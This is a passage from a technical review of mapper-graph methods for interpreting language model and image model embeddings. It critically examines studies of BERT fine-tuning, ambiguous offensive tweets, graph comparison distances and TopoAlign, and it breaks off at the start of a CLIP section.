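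The experts liked the speed of the summaries. E2 found them mostly accurate but "a bit generic". E5 could not tell whether the explanation of a long path was correct without opening every node on it. Several experts used the consistency score as a quick filter, and E3 said they would not read an explanation with a very low score. E6 wanted a reference point for what counts as a good score.

Yan and colleagues list 26 episodes in which an expert used an explanation to interpret part of a graph. They also recorded whether the expert already had an idea about that part before reading the explanation:

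| Expert's own idea beforehand | Episodes | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| General | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The experts confirmed 19 of the 26 explanations, but this is not an accuracy rate, because nobody knew the right answers. Experts with a concrete idea of their own rejected two of seven explanations, while the others rejected one of 19. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, and the elements varied in difficulty, but they fit the pattern expected if people accept a plausible explanation more readily when they have nothing to compare it with.

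In one of the episodes without a prior idea, E2 could not see what connected words such as "continue", "remain" and "account". GPT-4o described them as verbs in an economic context that express ongoing states. He checked the sentences, found this plausible, and concluded that the node represents continuity. It may, but "economic context" would fit many sentences in the World Factbook.

### What a consistent explanation proves

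A high consistency score shows that GPT-4o describes two very similar sets of sentences in similar ways. It does not show that the described property is why the vectors are close together. Yan and colleagues write in the revised paper that robustness indicates "stability rather than correctness".

The test is weak because even a random group of sentences would probably score highly. If a node contained 20 sentences drawn at random from the World Factbook, their variants would still be about countries and economies, so GPT-4o would probably produce a similar summary both times. The filter would not help, because random vectors are far apart, so the average distance between pairs would be large and most variants would pass. Scores for random groups of the same size would provide the reference point that E6 asked for.

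The second step of the test does reveal something about BERT, because a word's vector can't depend strongly on the exact wording if it stays near the node when the rest of the sentence changes. But the score doesn't count how many variants pass the filter, and it leaves out those whose vectors move away, which could show what the vector is sensitive to.

A better test would change the property that the explanation names. If a node supposedly represents "since" in the sense of time, one could change "since Monday" to "since Monday is a holiday" and check whether the vector leaves the node. Edits of similar size that preserve the meaning, such as "since Tuesday", would be the control. If only the first kind of edit moved the vector out of the node, the embedding would distinguish the two meanings. The trajectory for "about" comes close to such an experiment because BERT's own vectors determine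 where it crosses between components. But it is a single example without control edits, and GPT-4o chose the steps.

### Patterns that the prompt presupposes

The wording of the prompts adds to the risk that GPT-4o supplies the pattern itself. The node prompt requests the common usage of the words, discourages explaining them one by one, and gives no option to answer that they have nothing in common. Yan and colleagues added the list of linguistic properties because it produced more linguistic answers, so the kind of pattern found depends partly on the prompt.

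The path prompt goes further by describing the nodes as showing how usage "evolves" over time, although a path through a mapper graph has no time dimension and the user decides which end comes first. The explanation of the "since" path, which scored 0.8, describes a shift from time to cause, while Yan and colleagues describe the same path as running from cause to time. Both are correct because the order is arbitrary. The explanation of a path through the possessives in layer 12, which scored 0.83, describes a shift from personal belongings towards collective subjects. This gradient may be real, or GPT-4o may have offered the best one it could find because the prompt required it.

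The components to be explained also depend on the settings. With 20 intervals, one component in the last layer of the fine-tuned BERT-base contained three roles: social relations, originators and agents. With 50 intervals, originators formed their own component, and with 80, all three were nearly separate. GPT-4o produced a reasonable description each time, so a convincing explanation is not evidence that a component exists independently of the settings.

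Showing GPT-4o examples from outside a node would reduce the risk. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work by Mozannar and colleagues that describes clusters by contrasting examples inside them with examples outside. One could then test the description by giving a person only that description and a set of new sentences, half from the node and half from other clusters in the same slice, and asking which belong to the node. "Verbs in an economic context" would probably do badly in this test, even if it is true of every sentence in the node.

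Language models can also miss the real reason for a grouping. A comment on the post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a graph of features, which are patterns that a second network extracted from the activations of GPT-2, a small generative model. One large group of features responded to the previous token, and a language model's explanations of them were mostly wrong.

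### How much exists for large generative models

The largest fine-tuned model in *Explainable Mapper*, RoBERTa, has only 125 million parameters, although the paper's title refers to "LLM embedding spaces". Yan and colleagues leave generative models such as Llama and GPT to future work. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) again uses BERT-base to demonstrate its method for aligning mapper graphs.

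There appears to be no published mapper study of the raw activation vectors of a large generative model. The nearest work uses learned features instead. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies ball mapper to features from the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b, which has about two billion parameters. BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family* offers topological tools for exploring the features of two models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. All three models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

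Topological research on larger models mostly uses persistent homology, as in the study of adversarial inputs to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the work on hidden layers that *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026) reviews also uses it, as does *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (2025), which examines models' written reasoning.

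*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that raw weights or activations of language models yield only "limited insights", but it gives no example of a failed attempt. Building a graph from 27,504 points with 768 dimensions took about two seconds on a laptop, so size need not be an obstacle.

The method would need changes, however, to work on most generative models, where a token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it. Replacing a later word cannot change the vector, so every such variant would pass the Verification Agent's filter. The vector for "since" would also be identical in "since Monday" and "since it rained" if the preceding text were the same, because the words that determine its meaning come after it. A study of word meanings in these models would have to use the vectors of later tokens and change the words before them.

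## What fine-tuning does to a language model's embeddings

In the Mapper graph of the fine-tuned BERT-base's last layer, "since" meaning time and "since" meaning "because" lie in separate components. Yan and colleagues compared the layers of an already fine-tuned model, so their graphs do not show how much of this separation came from fine-tuning. That requires graphing the same words before, during and after fine-tuning. *TopoBERT* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced an interactive tool for doing so.

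### A graph for every fifth update

The tool covers BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and the much smaller BERT-Tiny, fine-tuned on three tasks. Two tasks use prepositions from the STREUSLE collection. In one, the model predicts a preposition's role in the sentence, and in the other it predicts the preposition's function, which is the sense the preposition itself contributes. In the third task, the model predicts the grammatical relation between two words. Each point in this task is the two words' vectors joined end to end, which gives 1,536 numbers for BERT-base.

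Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps called updates, each using a batch of 32 examples in this study. Rathore and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every 5 updates (every 15 for BERT-Tiny), ran the training examples through each copy, and kept the vectors from every layer. Users can step through the graphs of one layer over time, or through successive layers at one point in training. All the graphs for a given task use the same examples and differ only in the vectors. The lens is the L2 norm, with 50 intervals and 50% overlap. DBSCAN runs with minPts = 3 and a radius chosen by the elbow rule.

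To follow a word, the user must search for it in every graph, and the program highlights the nodes that contain it. One of the five language researchers who tried the tool asked for ready-made animations instead. *TopoAlign* later aligned such graphs automatically, for BERT at epochs 2 and 6.

### Late layers change early

Before BERT-base was fine-tuned to predict roles, the graphs of layers 9 and 12 each had one large chain of nodes, most with mixed labels, surrounded by isolated nodes. Afterwards, they had many disconnected chains, most with a single label. Layer 1's graph looked much the same before and after.

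Most of the change came early. In the last layer, purity rose sharply between updates 5 and 70, and only slightly more by update 175. Rathore and colleagues observe that the structure seems to settle well before the model has converged. But purity can't exceed 1, so it stops registering change once most nodes contain only one label, even if the labels are still moving apart.

Two members of the team, Zhou and Srikumar, had already measured such movements without mapper in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT-base to predict functions and measured the distance from each of the 40 labels to its nearest neighbouring label. All 40 distances grew, by 5.29 on average. But the labels kept much of their original arrangement. Even in the higher layers, the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

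The separation is specific to the task. When Zhou and Srikumar instead fine-tuned the model to tag parts of speech, which requires it to treat all prepositions alike, all 40 distances between functions shrank. A new classifier trained on the resulting vectors predicted functions with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 87.8% before any fine-tuning.

Model size also matters. After fine-tuning on roles, the last-layer graphs of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base consisted of isolated, fairly pure chains, while the graph of BERT-Tiny still had several long mixed chains in the centre. The general effect is visible without mapper, since t-SNE plots of BERT-base also showed tighter, better separated classes after fine-tuning.

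### What the mixed chains contain

One mixed chain, from layer 9 of BERT-base at update 50, combined the roles "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme". The sentences were all about money, though the roles have little in common, so the model had apparently grouped the prepositions by the topic of the sentence. One could check this by replacing the words for money and seeing whether the vectors leave the chain. Update 50 falls within the period of rapid change, so the mixing may have been temporary.

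In the grammar task, one node contained both adjective-noun and noun-noun pairs, then split into a branch for each. The two labels are similar, since both describe a word that modifies a noun.

A chain can also separate uses that the labels group together. In RoBERTa-base, tokens of "as" with the role "Identity" formed one chain, in which uses at the start of a sentence ("As a teacher, she…") were separate from later uses. Fine-tuning did not train the model to separate them, so the difference probably comes from pretraining or just from word position. Rathore and colleagues suggest that linguists could use such chains to refine their categories.

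### Does purity predict accuracy?

Rathore and colleagues compared the entropy-based purity described earlier, averaged over the nodes, with accuracy on separate validation examples. The correlation across updates was highest in layer 9, at 0.930. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise quickly and then level off, and any two curves of that shape correlate strongly. Comparing several models after the same number of updates would show whether purity measures anything beyond how far training has progressed.

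The measure also gives small nodes high scores even when their labels all differ. The role task has 47 labels, so a node of three prepositions with three different roles scores 1 − log 3 / log 47, or about 0.71.

A second test predicted whether the model would classify each validation example correctly. The program attached the example to a node containing its nearest training example and based the prediction on that node's purity. The model classified about 80% of the examples correctly. When high purity predicted a correct classification, the prediction was right more often than that, but the rule missed some of the examples the model classified correctly. In one error, a validation example of "on" with the label "Topic" was attached to a chain of "on" tokens labelled "Circumstance", and the model also classified it as "Circumstance".

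Graphs built from training examples probably exaggerate how well the model separates new ones. Zhou and Srikumar found that the correlation between role-label distances in the training and test sets fell from 0.82 before fine-tuning to 0.52 after.

### Tweets that divide their readers

Both studies treat the labels as correct, but people disagree about the right label for some texts. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) asked how a fine-tuned model arranges such texts. They represented each text by its 1,024-number CLS vector from the last layer of RoBERTa-Large.

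The texts came from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021), which collected 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five Americans judged whether each tweet was offensive, and the majority decided its label. Each tweet's level of agreement is A++ if all five agreed, A+ if four did, and A0 if the vote was three to two. Leonardelli and colleagues discarded the work of careless annotators. After reading the A0 tweets, they attributed most of the disagreement to genuine differences of interpretation, for example over rhetorical questions or anger with no clear target.

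Rair and colleagues fine-tuned the model for three epochs on the majority labels from all three levels, then built separate graphs for the A0, A+ and A++ tweets in the test set. They used six lenses:

- the position along the line between the average vectors of the two classes
- the first PCA direction
- eccentricity, defined as the largest cosine distance to any training tweet
- the L2 norm
- two random directions, as baselines

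The cover had 40 intervals with 30% overlap. The clustering algorithm was HDBSCAN, a variant of DBSCAN that adapts to local density and needs no fixed radius. It used cosine distance and a minimum cluster size of two tweets.

### Component purity

Rair and colleagues measured purity for a whole component rather than a node. If component C has nodes n₁, n₂, … and c is its most common label, then

CP = (number of entries in the nodes of C with label c) / (total number of entries in the nodes of C)

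A tweet that belongs to two nodes counts twice. If a component has a node of six tweets, all labeled "offensive", and a node of four, three of them labeled "offensive", the component's purity is 9/10. Unlike the node-wise purity of Purvine and colleagues, this measure takes the proportions of the labels into account. With two labels, it cannot fall below 0.5.

The label can be either the model's prediction or the annotators' majority label, which the table calls the true label. The percentages of components are averages over the six lenses:

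| | A0 | A+ | A++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tweets | 856 | 909 | 1,292 |
| Model's accuracy | 61.5% | 82.2% | 95.4% |
| Components at least 90% pure in predicted label | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Components at least 90% pure in true label | 31.5% | 54.8% | 81.8% |

Fine-tuning increased the components' purity in true label at every level of agreement, with the smallest increase for A0. It also increased the share of edges that join nodes with the same majority label. In the A0 graph for the PCA lens, only one component passed gradually from "non-offensive" to "offensive" predictions. Nearly all the others had a single predicted label.

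True-label purity falls largely because accuracy falls. If all the predictions in a component are the same, its true-label purity depends on how many of them are correct. If each prediction has an independent 61.5% chance of being correct, a component of 20 tweets has about a 0.5% chance of being at least 90% pure in true label. At 95.4% accuracy, that chance is about 94%. A component of only two tweets has a 53% chance even at the lower accuracy, because two tweets often share a label by luck. The 31.5% figure therefore depends heavily on how many components are tiny.

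The figures also weight a component of two tweets the same as one of 200. For one random lens, 94.7% of the A0 components were pure in predicted label, a percentage that 18 out of 19 would give.

Rair and colleagues also report that a component's most common predicted label matches its most common true label 77.7% of the time for A0, 94.1% for A+ and 97.1% for A++. Their formula covers every component, but they write in an appendix that the figures cover only pure ones. If the appendix is right, the A0 figure leaves out most of the components, including the most ambiguous.

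Discarding points could also raise the purity. With the class-average and PCA lenses, HDBSCAN treated about 26% of the A0 tweets as noise, and Rair and colleagues think that tweets near the boundary between the classes were especially likely to be discarded. This can't be the whole explanation, because only 3.8% of the A0 tweets were lost with the eccentricity lens, and all the components were still pure in predicted label.

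### Five other models

Rair and colleagues repeated the analysis with five other encoder models, the type to which BERT belongs. Their main text describes the prediction purity of these models as near-perfect, but the appendix gives much lower figures for some of them:

| Model | Accuracy, A0 | Pure in predicted label, A0 | Pure in true label, A0 | Pure in predicted label, A++ | Pure in true label, A++ |
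|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.7% | 59.2% | 30.2% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| DistilBERT | 60.6% | 62.8% | 28.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| E5-base | 61.2% | 78.3% | 31.7% | 91.1% | 69.6% |
| MiniLM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 34.5% | 94.5% | 73.3% |
| DeBERTa-base | 60.2% | 88.4% | 31.1% | 95.0% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 61.5% | 98.0% | 31.5% | 99.5% | 81.8% |

In all six models, the gap between the two kinds of purity is largest for A0. Prediction purity varies widely, although the models are almost equally accurate on these tweets. BERT-base may place opposite predictions closer together than RoBERTa-Large does. Its components may also simply be larger, and a single edge between two pure nodes with opposite predictions can turn two pure components into a mixed one. The number and size of the components would help distinguish these explanations.

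### Several regions, one flat boundary

In the RoBERTa-Large graphs, each class occupies several components. Rair and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning arranges each class in disconnected, non-convex regions, and suggest that this helps explain why linear classifiers often fail on embeddings. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so two separate clumps do not form a convex region because the line between them crosses the gap.

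But a linear classifier can separate classes that are each split into several clumps. It chooses a class by the sign of w · x + b, so its boundary is flat and any number of clumps can lie on either side. Suppose offensive tweets form clumps around (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, 10), and non-offensive ones around (−1, 0), (−1, 5) and (−1, 10). A mapper graph of these tweets could have six components, three per class, even though the vertical axis separates the classes perfectly.

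If the two middle clumps change places, a non-offensive clump lies directly between two offensive ones, and no straight line can separate the classes. The mapper graph could still have the same six pure components, because it shows which clusters share points but not how the components lie relative to one another. The number of components also depends on the cover, and Rair and colleagues found that narrower intervals broke the graphs into more components.

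Zhou and Srikumar tested separability directly. Their method divides the points into single-label clusters whose convex hulls (the smallest convex regions containing each cluster's points) do not overlap. If each label needs only one cluster, a linear classifier can separate the labels. In the last layer of BERT-base, this was true of the role, function and grammar tasks both before and after fine-tuning. The exception was a task with 50 types of question, which needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after. *TopoBERT*'s graphs for the role task had mixed nodes before fine-tuning and many separate chains after it. Since a linear classifier was enough for that task in both cases, neither feature implies that the classes need a curved boundary.

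Some of this separability comes from the number of dimensions alone. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can split d + 1 points into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie in a flat subspace of fewer dimensions. BERT-base embeddings have 768 dimensions, and two role labels together have fewer than 200 training examples on average. Part-of-speech tagging is a harder case because an average pair of labels has almost 2,000 examples, but each label still needed only one cluster.

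The tweets are limited evidence for the same reason. The A0 graphs contain at most 856 points from a 1,024-dimensional space, so a flat boundary almost certainly exists for any labelling of them, even a random one. That boundary might not work on new tweets, though. A better test would be to train a linear classifier on the vectors of the training tweets and measure how often it reproduces RoBERTa-Large's predictions on the test tweets.

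An even more direct test of convexity uses the classification head, the part of the model that turns the CLS vector into a prediction. Hugging Face's standard head for RoBERTa passes the vector through a tanh layer and then an output layer, so its decision boundary can be curved. One could take two vectors from different "offensive" components, feed the head points along the straight line between them, and check whether the prediction ever changes.

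### Is the model overconfident?

Rair and colleagues found that the model assigns one label to a whole region even where people disagree. They connect this with overconfidence on ambiguous texts.

High prediction purity is partly built into the method. In the standard design, the prediction depends only on the last layer's CLS vector, which is also the vector that mapper clusters. Two tweets with nearly the same vector will therefore get the same prediction unless they lie close to the decision boundary, and fine-tuning tends to leave fewer tweets there because it moves the classes apart. The lower figures for BERT-base show that near-perfect purity isn't guaranteed. Purity also doesn't measure the model's confidence. A component is 100% pure whether the model gives every tweet in it a 55% probability of being offensive or a 99% probability.

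The direct evidence of overconfidence is three A0 tweets from components with mixed true labels. The model classified all three as non-offensive with 96.4% to 97.2% confidence, but the majority label for two of them was "offensive". Rair and colleagues chose the tweets as illustrations, so these examples do not show how confident the model is on a typical A0 tweet.

Researchers usually check a model's confidence against its accuracy. For example, 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) show in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that this check fails on ambiguous texts. A perfect model of human judgement would assign 60% to a label that 60% of people choose. It would always predict the majority label, so it would appear badly underconfident on this check.

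They propose comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes for each text. For two labels, their main measure is the difference between the model's probability of "offensive" and the share of annotators who chose it. In one of the three examples, three of five annotators chose "offensive" and the model gave that label 2.8%, so the distance is 0.572. A second measure subtracts the entropy of the votes from the entropy of the model's probabilities. Here it is 0.13 − 0.67 = −0.54, and the negative sign means the model was more certain than the annotators. If the average over all A0 tweets were also clearly negative, that would be evidence of overconfidence.

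Baan and colleagues tried their measures on a RoBERTa model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs of sentences with 100 votes each. The model's average distance from human judgement was 0.26. A common correction for overconfidence reduced the conventional calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced this distance only to 0.22.

Five votes per tweet give only a rough estimate of what people in general think. If 80% of all readers would call a tweet offensive, five random readers have about a 26% chance of splitting three to two. Some A0 tweets are therefore less ambiguous than they appear, and a fair test would need more votes or a correction for this error. Two competitions have scored models against the full set of votes. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which included the same tweets, ranked models mainly by how well their probabilities matched the annotators'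 votes, and its successor, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), dropped accuracy-style scores.

Mapper could add to this comparison by showing where the mismatch occurs. Colouring each node by the average difference between the model's probability and the annotators' share would show whether overconfident predictions cluster around particular topics or phrases. Graphs of earlier layers would also be useful, because the vectors there determine the prediction less directly. If A0 tweets already formed components with a single predicted label in a middle layer, the model would have begun to separate these disputed tweets by label well before its final step.

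## Comparing graphs across layers, training stages and models

Two mapper graphs are hard to compare by eye, even when they come from the same inputs. For example, anyone using *TopoBERT* to follow a word through fine-tuning has to search for it in each graph. A force-directed layout may put a branch on the left of one drawing and at the bottom of the other, and the drawings don't show which nodes correspond. The graphs also usually have different numbers of nodes. Colouring the nodes by label helps, but two nodes of the same colour may contain entirely different words.

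### The cost of exact distances

Mathematicians have defined several distances between Reeb graphs that also work for mapper graphs. One of them, the interleaving distance, is the smallest number of steps by which the slices of both graphs must be widened before each graph maps consistently into the widened version of the other. Widening the slices makes separate clusters merge. *Towards an Optimal Bound for the Interleaving Distance on Mapper Graphs* (Chambers, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a straight chain of nodes and a chain that opens into a loop of height 11. The distance between them is 3, a quarter of the loop's height, rounded up.

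Computing this distance is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for all large graphs. Chambers and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound, which equalled the true distance in the small examples where they knew it. They used the bound to sort 60 silhouettes of apples, cups, forks and other objects into six classes, with 92% accuracy. Each silhouette's graph had only 10 intervals, compared with 40 or more in most studies of neural networks.

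Speed is one problem with using the interleaving distance for neural networks. Another is that the distance depends on a graph's shape and lens values but not on what its nodes contain. If one fork separates horses from deer and another with the same shape and lens values separates frogs from cats, the distance between them would be zero. A useful comparison of two layers must also account for which inputs each layer groups together.

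### A distance based on optimal transport

Zhou, Jenne and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*, introduced a distance that does this and is much easier to compute. They treat a mapper graph as a hypergraph, which is like a graph except that its edges, called hyperedges, can contain any number of vertices. Each activation vector becomes a vertex, and each mapper node becomes a hyperedge that contains the vectors in its cluster. Three sets of numbers describe the hypergraph:

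- Each vector x has a weight μ(x), and these weights add up to 1.
- Each cluster y has a weight ν(y), and these also add up to 1.
- Each pair of a vector and a cluster has a number ω(x, y), which records how the two are related.

The weights can all be equal. In the ResNet-18 experiments, however, a vector's weight was proportional to the number of clusters it belonged to, and a cluster's weight was proportional to the total weight of its vectors.

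The simplest choice for ω is the incidence relation, which is 1 if point x belongs to cluster y and 0 otherwise. The alternatives use the shortest path through the mapper graph from any cluster containing x to y. The length of a step between two overlapping clusters is either 1 minus their Jaccard similarity or 1 divided by the number of points they share.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving piles of material into a new arrangement at the lowest cost. Here the piles are the weights. Let ξ(y, y′) be the amount of weight that moves from cluster y in one graph to cluster y′ in the other, and let π(x, x′) be the same for vectors. The squared distance is the minimum, over all possible π and ξ, of

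Σ (ω(x, y) − ω′(x′, y′))² π(x, x′) ξ(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all the vectors and clusters of both graphs. The total is small if matched vectors have similar relations to matched clusters.

If both graphs come from the same images, each image can match itself, so only ξ has to be found. Apart from a constant factor, the cost of moving one unit of weight from y to y′ is then Σ (ω(x, y) − ω′(x, y′))², summed over the images x. (The paper's formula sums over all pairs of images, but pairs of different images have zero weight when each image matches itself.) With the incidence relation, this cost is the number of images in exactly one of the two clusters. For example, if clusters of 10 and 8 images share 6 images, the cost is 4 + 2 = 6.

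The ξ values give a soft matching, since a cluster can split its weight among several clusters in the other graph. In a small example from the paper, one cluster received a weight of 0.24 from one cluster in the other graph and 0.12 from a second. It therefore corresponds two thirds to the first and one third to the second, and Zhou and colleagues draw these proportions as a pie chart.

The computation starts from random values and may not find the best solution. In 20 runs on the same example, with π also unknown, the smallest distance was 0.108. Another solution, with a distance of 0.137, matched one of the clusters quite differently.

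### ResNet-18 from layer 4 to layer 16

Zhou and colleagues built graphs from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using one random patch or one foreground patch from each. They count 16 convolutional layers in ResNet-18 and report the distance between layer 16 and each of layers 4, 8 and 12–15. They expected this distance to shrink with depth as the network became better at separating the classes.

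The distance generally did shrink for both kinds of patch with the incidence relation, but it rose sharply at layer 14 with either of the path-based relations. Zhou and colleagues write that this rise needs further study. They prefer the incidence relation because they think the graph's connectivity depends more on whether two clusters intersect than on how many points they share.

This reason is strange because the incidence version, which compares clusters only by their members, uses connectivity the least. If a loop depends on a single image shared by two clusters, removing that image from one of them breaks the loop but changes the cost of any match by at most 1. The path-based versions do respond to such breaks, but no path exists between separate components, so the distance depends on the number used for a missing path. If the graph of layer 14 has more components than those of neighbouring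 layers, that alone might explain the rise.

The shrinking distance also does not show that the classes become better separated. The calculation uses no labels, and nearby layers would probably resemble each other even in an untrained network, because each layer computes its output from earlier layers.

Cluster size also affects the result. The cost between a cluster of 2,000 images and one of 50 is at least 1,950, while the cost between two clusters of three images is at most 6, even if they share no images. A layer with large clusters will therefore be far from a layer with small ones, even if both keep the classes apart.

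An experiment with 3D models in the same paper illustrates this effect for multiscale mapper, which builds a series of graphs from increasingly coarse covers. Six intervals might become three, for example. Each interval of one cover lies inside an interval of the next, so one can trace how small clusters combine into larger ones.

Zhou and colleagues produced such a series from computer models of an armadillo and a rabbit. They simulated heat spreading from one point of the model and grouped the points that became warm enough, instead of slicing by a lens. They repeated this from other points until the groups covered the whole model, then applied the same process to the resulting graph. The armadillo's 17,483 points gave graphs of 506, 147, 54 and 23 nodes. The distance from the finest graph increased at every step, as it should.

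But the armadillo stayed the same, and only the coarseness of the graph changed. In ResNet-18, the elbow rule set a new ε for each layer, so coarseness could also vary between layers. Shuffling the images among each graph's clusters, while keeping the cluster sizes fixed, would show how much of the distance between two layers comes from coarseness alone.

The soft matching gives clearer results than the distance. Zhou and colleagues coloured the nodes of layer 15 that contained a single class, then transferred each colour to the best-matching nodes in layer 16. Many nodes received the colour of their true class, and the method matched two whole branches of layer 15 to the right branches of layer 16. Since the matching does not use labels, this is good evidence that it finds corresponding parts of the two graphs.

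### Two graphs in one layout

*TopoAlign*, which Yan and colleagues released in May 2026, is an interactive program that shows where two graphs correspond instead of computing an overall distance. Both graphs must come from the same inputs and use the same settings, although ε still comes from the elbow rule. The program adds a cross edge between any two nodes, one from each graph, that share at least one input, and weights it by their Jaccard similarity. For example, nodes of 10 and 8 inputs that share 6 contain 12 different inputs in total, so their cross edge has a weight of 6/12 = 0.5.

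TopoAlign then lays out both graphs together by minimising the energy

E₁ + E₂ + λ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²

Here pᵢ is the position of node i on the page, wᵢⱼ is the weight of a cross edge, and the sum runs over all cross edges. E₁ and E₂ are the ordinary force-directed energies of the two graphs. Each adds (‖pᵤ − pᵥ‖ − ℓ)² for every edge, which keeps edge lengths close to ℓ. Each also adds c/‖pᵤ − pᵥ‖ for every pair of nodes, with c constant, which keeps nodes apart. The last term pulls nodes with shared inputs towards the same place. The program then moves the two graphs apart to show them side by side.

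The user sets λ. At λ = 0 the layouts are independent, and at λ = 1 matching nodes have similar positions. A high λ makes any two graphs with shared inputs look more alike, so how similar the drawings look does not measure how similar the models are.

### Matching regions and five patterns

To find matching regions, TopoAlign applies spectral clustering to the joint graph, which consists of both mapper graphs and the cross edges:

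1. Make a table W in which every edge of the first graph has the weight α, every edge of the second β, and every cross edge γ. Pairs of nodes without an edge get 0.
2. Compute L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal table of each node's total edge weight.
3. Use the first k eigenvectors of L to give each node k coordinates. Nodes in the same densely connected part of the graph get similar coordinates.
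4. Group the nodes by these coordinates with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The number k comes from the first bend in the sorted eigenvalues.

A group usually contains nodes from both graphs, and these two sets of nodes are a pair of matching regions. The program classifies each pair by how its components correspond:

| Pattern | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One component | One component |
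| Fan-out | One component | Several components |
| Fan-in | Several components | One component |
| Crossing | Several components | Several components, with partly overlapping contents |
| Vanishing or appearance | A component in only one of the graphs | No counterpart |

By default, α, β and γ are all 1, so the Jaccard similarities affect the drawing but not the matching. A cross edge between two nodes that share one word out of a hundred counts as much in the matching as one between two identical nodes.

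To make a region easier to read, TopoAlign can merge linked nodes into supernodes. It chooses merges that concentrate the cross edges, as measured by entropy. A supernode's entropy is 0 if all its cross edges lead to one partner, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they divide equally between two. Merging stops when it no longer lowers the weighted average entropy.

### BERT at epochs 2 and 6

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for six epochs to predict the roles of 4,872 words, mostly prepositions, from STREUSLE. They compared the last layer at epochs 2 and 6. At epoch 6, components with mixed labels were less common and the roles were more clearly separated.

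In the clearest example, a region at epoch 2 mixed uses of "like" in two roles, "Theme" (as in "it seems like it's healthier") and "Manner" (as in "I felt like I was in heaven"). The model classified 64.5% of the words in this region correctly. By epoch 6 the two uses had separated completely, and accuracy was 100%. The region may be small, since 20 correct out of 31 would give 64.5%.

Other regions showed different patterns. A component for the role "Whole", which includes the "my" in "my hair", matched one-to-one, with 100% accuracy at both epochs. A component of "since", "as" and "after" merged with a component of "for". In a region that Yan and colleagues classify as a crossing, the roles "Time", "StartTime" and "Circumstance" were partly mixed at epoch 2 and separate at epoch 6. The mixing appears as three cross edges, each representing a single word whose label differs from that of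 most words in its supernode, so a few words can determine the pattern.

All the words came from the training set, so these appear to be training accuracies. As with the earlier graphs of fine-tuned models, memorisation may explain part of the separation, and uses of "like" from outside the training set might not separate as cleanly.

Yan and colleagues suggest that late splits within a role may indicate overfitting. The component for the role "Identity" divided into three, one with "as" and two with "of", although all of these words have the same label. A model could separate "as" from "of" without memorising anything, because they are different words. The split of "of" into two components is more suggestive of overfitting. Testing this would require adding unseen uses of "of" to the graph and checking whether they join either component or lie outside both. A slightly smaller ε at epoch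 6 could also have caused the split.

The matching procedure strongly affects the patterns. With the default weights, TopoAlign found 78 pairs of regions and cut one epoch-2 component into seven pieces, each with its own match. When Yan and colleagues increased the weight of the edges within the epoch-2 graph, the seven pieces became one region again. So the same change could appear as seven separate matches or as one component splitting into several.

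The examples above put extra weight on epoch 2. This keeps the earlier components whole and makes splits easier to find, while extra weight on epoch 6 would make merges easier to find. If fine-tuning mainly separates meanings, fan-outs should outnumber fan-ins under both weightings, but the paper does not give these counts.

### Across layers and model sizes

Yan and colleagues had shown in their earlier study of "since" that the grouping shifts from word form to role across layers, and they found the same shift for the whole set of words. In layer 3 of the fine-tuned BERT-base, each component contained occurrences of one word, whatever their role. In layer 7, most components had a single role, but many roles were spread over several components. By layer 12, the components that shared a role had merged. The model therefore seems to make finer distinctions in its middle layers than the labels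 require, and to drop some of them before it makes its prediction.

But the groups in layer 7 may reflect different words with the same role rather than distinctions of meaning.

As in *TopoBERT*, BERT-Tiny's last layer mixed the roles more than BERT-base's did. In BERT-Tiny's worst region, which mixed three roles of "like", it classified 58% of the words correctly, compared with 100% for BERT-base. In its best region, which contained only "for" with the role "Theme", both models reached 100%. Yan and colleagues selected these extremes, so the figures do not measure the typical difference between the models.

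One component, containing uses of "with" in the role "Theme", appeared only in the graph for BERT-base. Yan and colleagues infer that BERT-Tiny has not learned this feature. But DBSCAN might have discarded these uses as noise or distributed them among other nodes, and BERT-Tiny might still classify them correctly. Its accuracy on "with" would show whether it has learned the feature.

They recommend that fine-tuning for small models focus on difficult distinctions, such as the roles of "like". A plain list of BERT-Tiny's errors would show these distinctions without a graph, as with the misclassified images in MIAT.

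### Images and captions in CLIP

CLIP converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space and is trained to place each image close to its caption. Yan and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from the MS COCO collection and paired each with the closest of its five captions in CLIP's space. They built one graph from the image vectors and another from the caption vectors. The lens was the cosine distance between each image and its caption.

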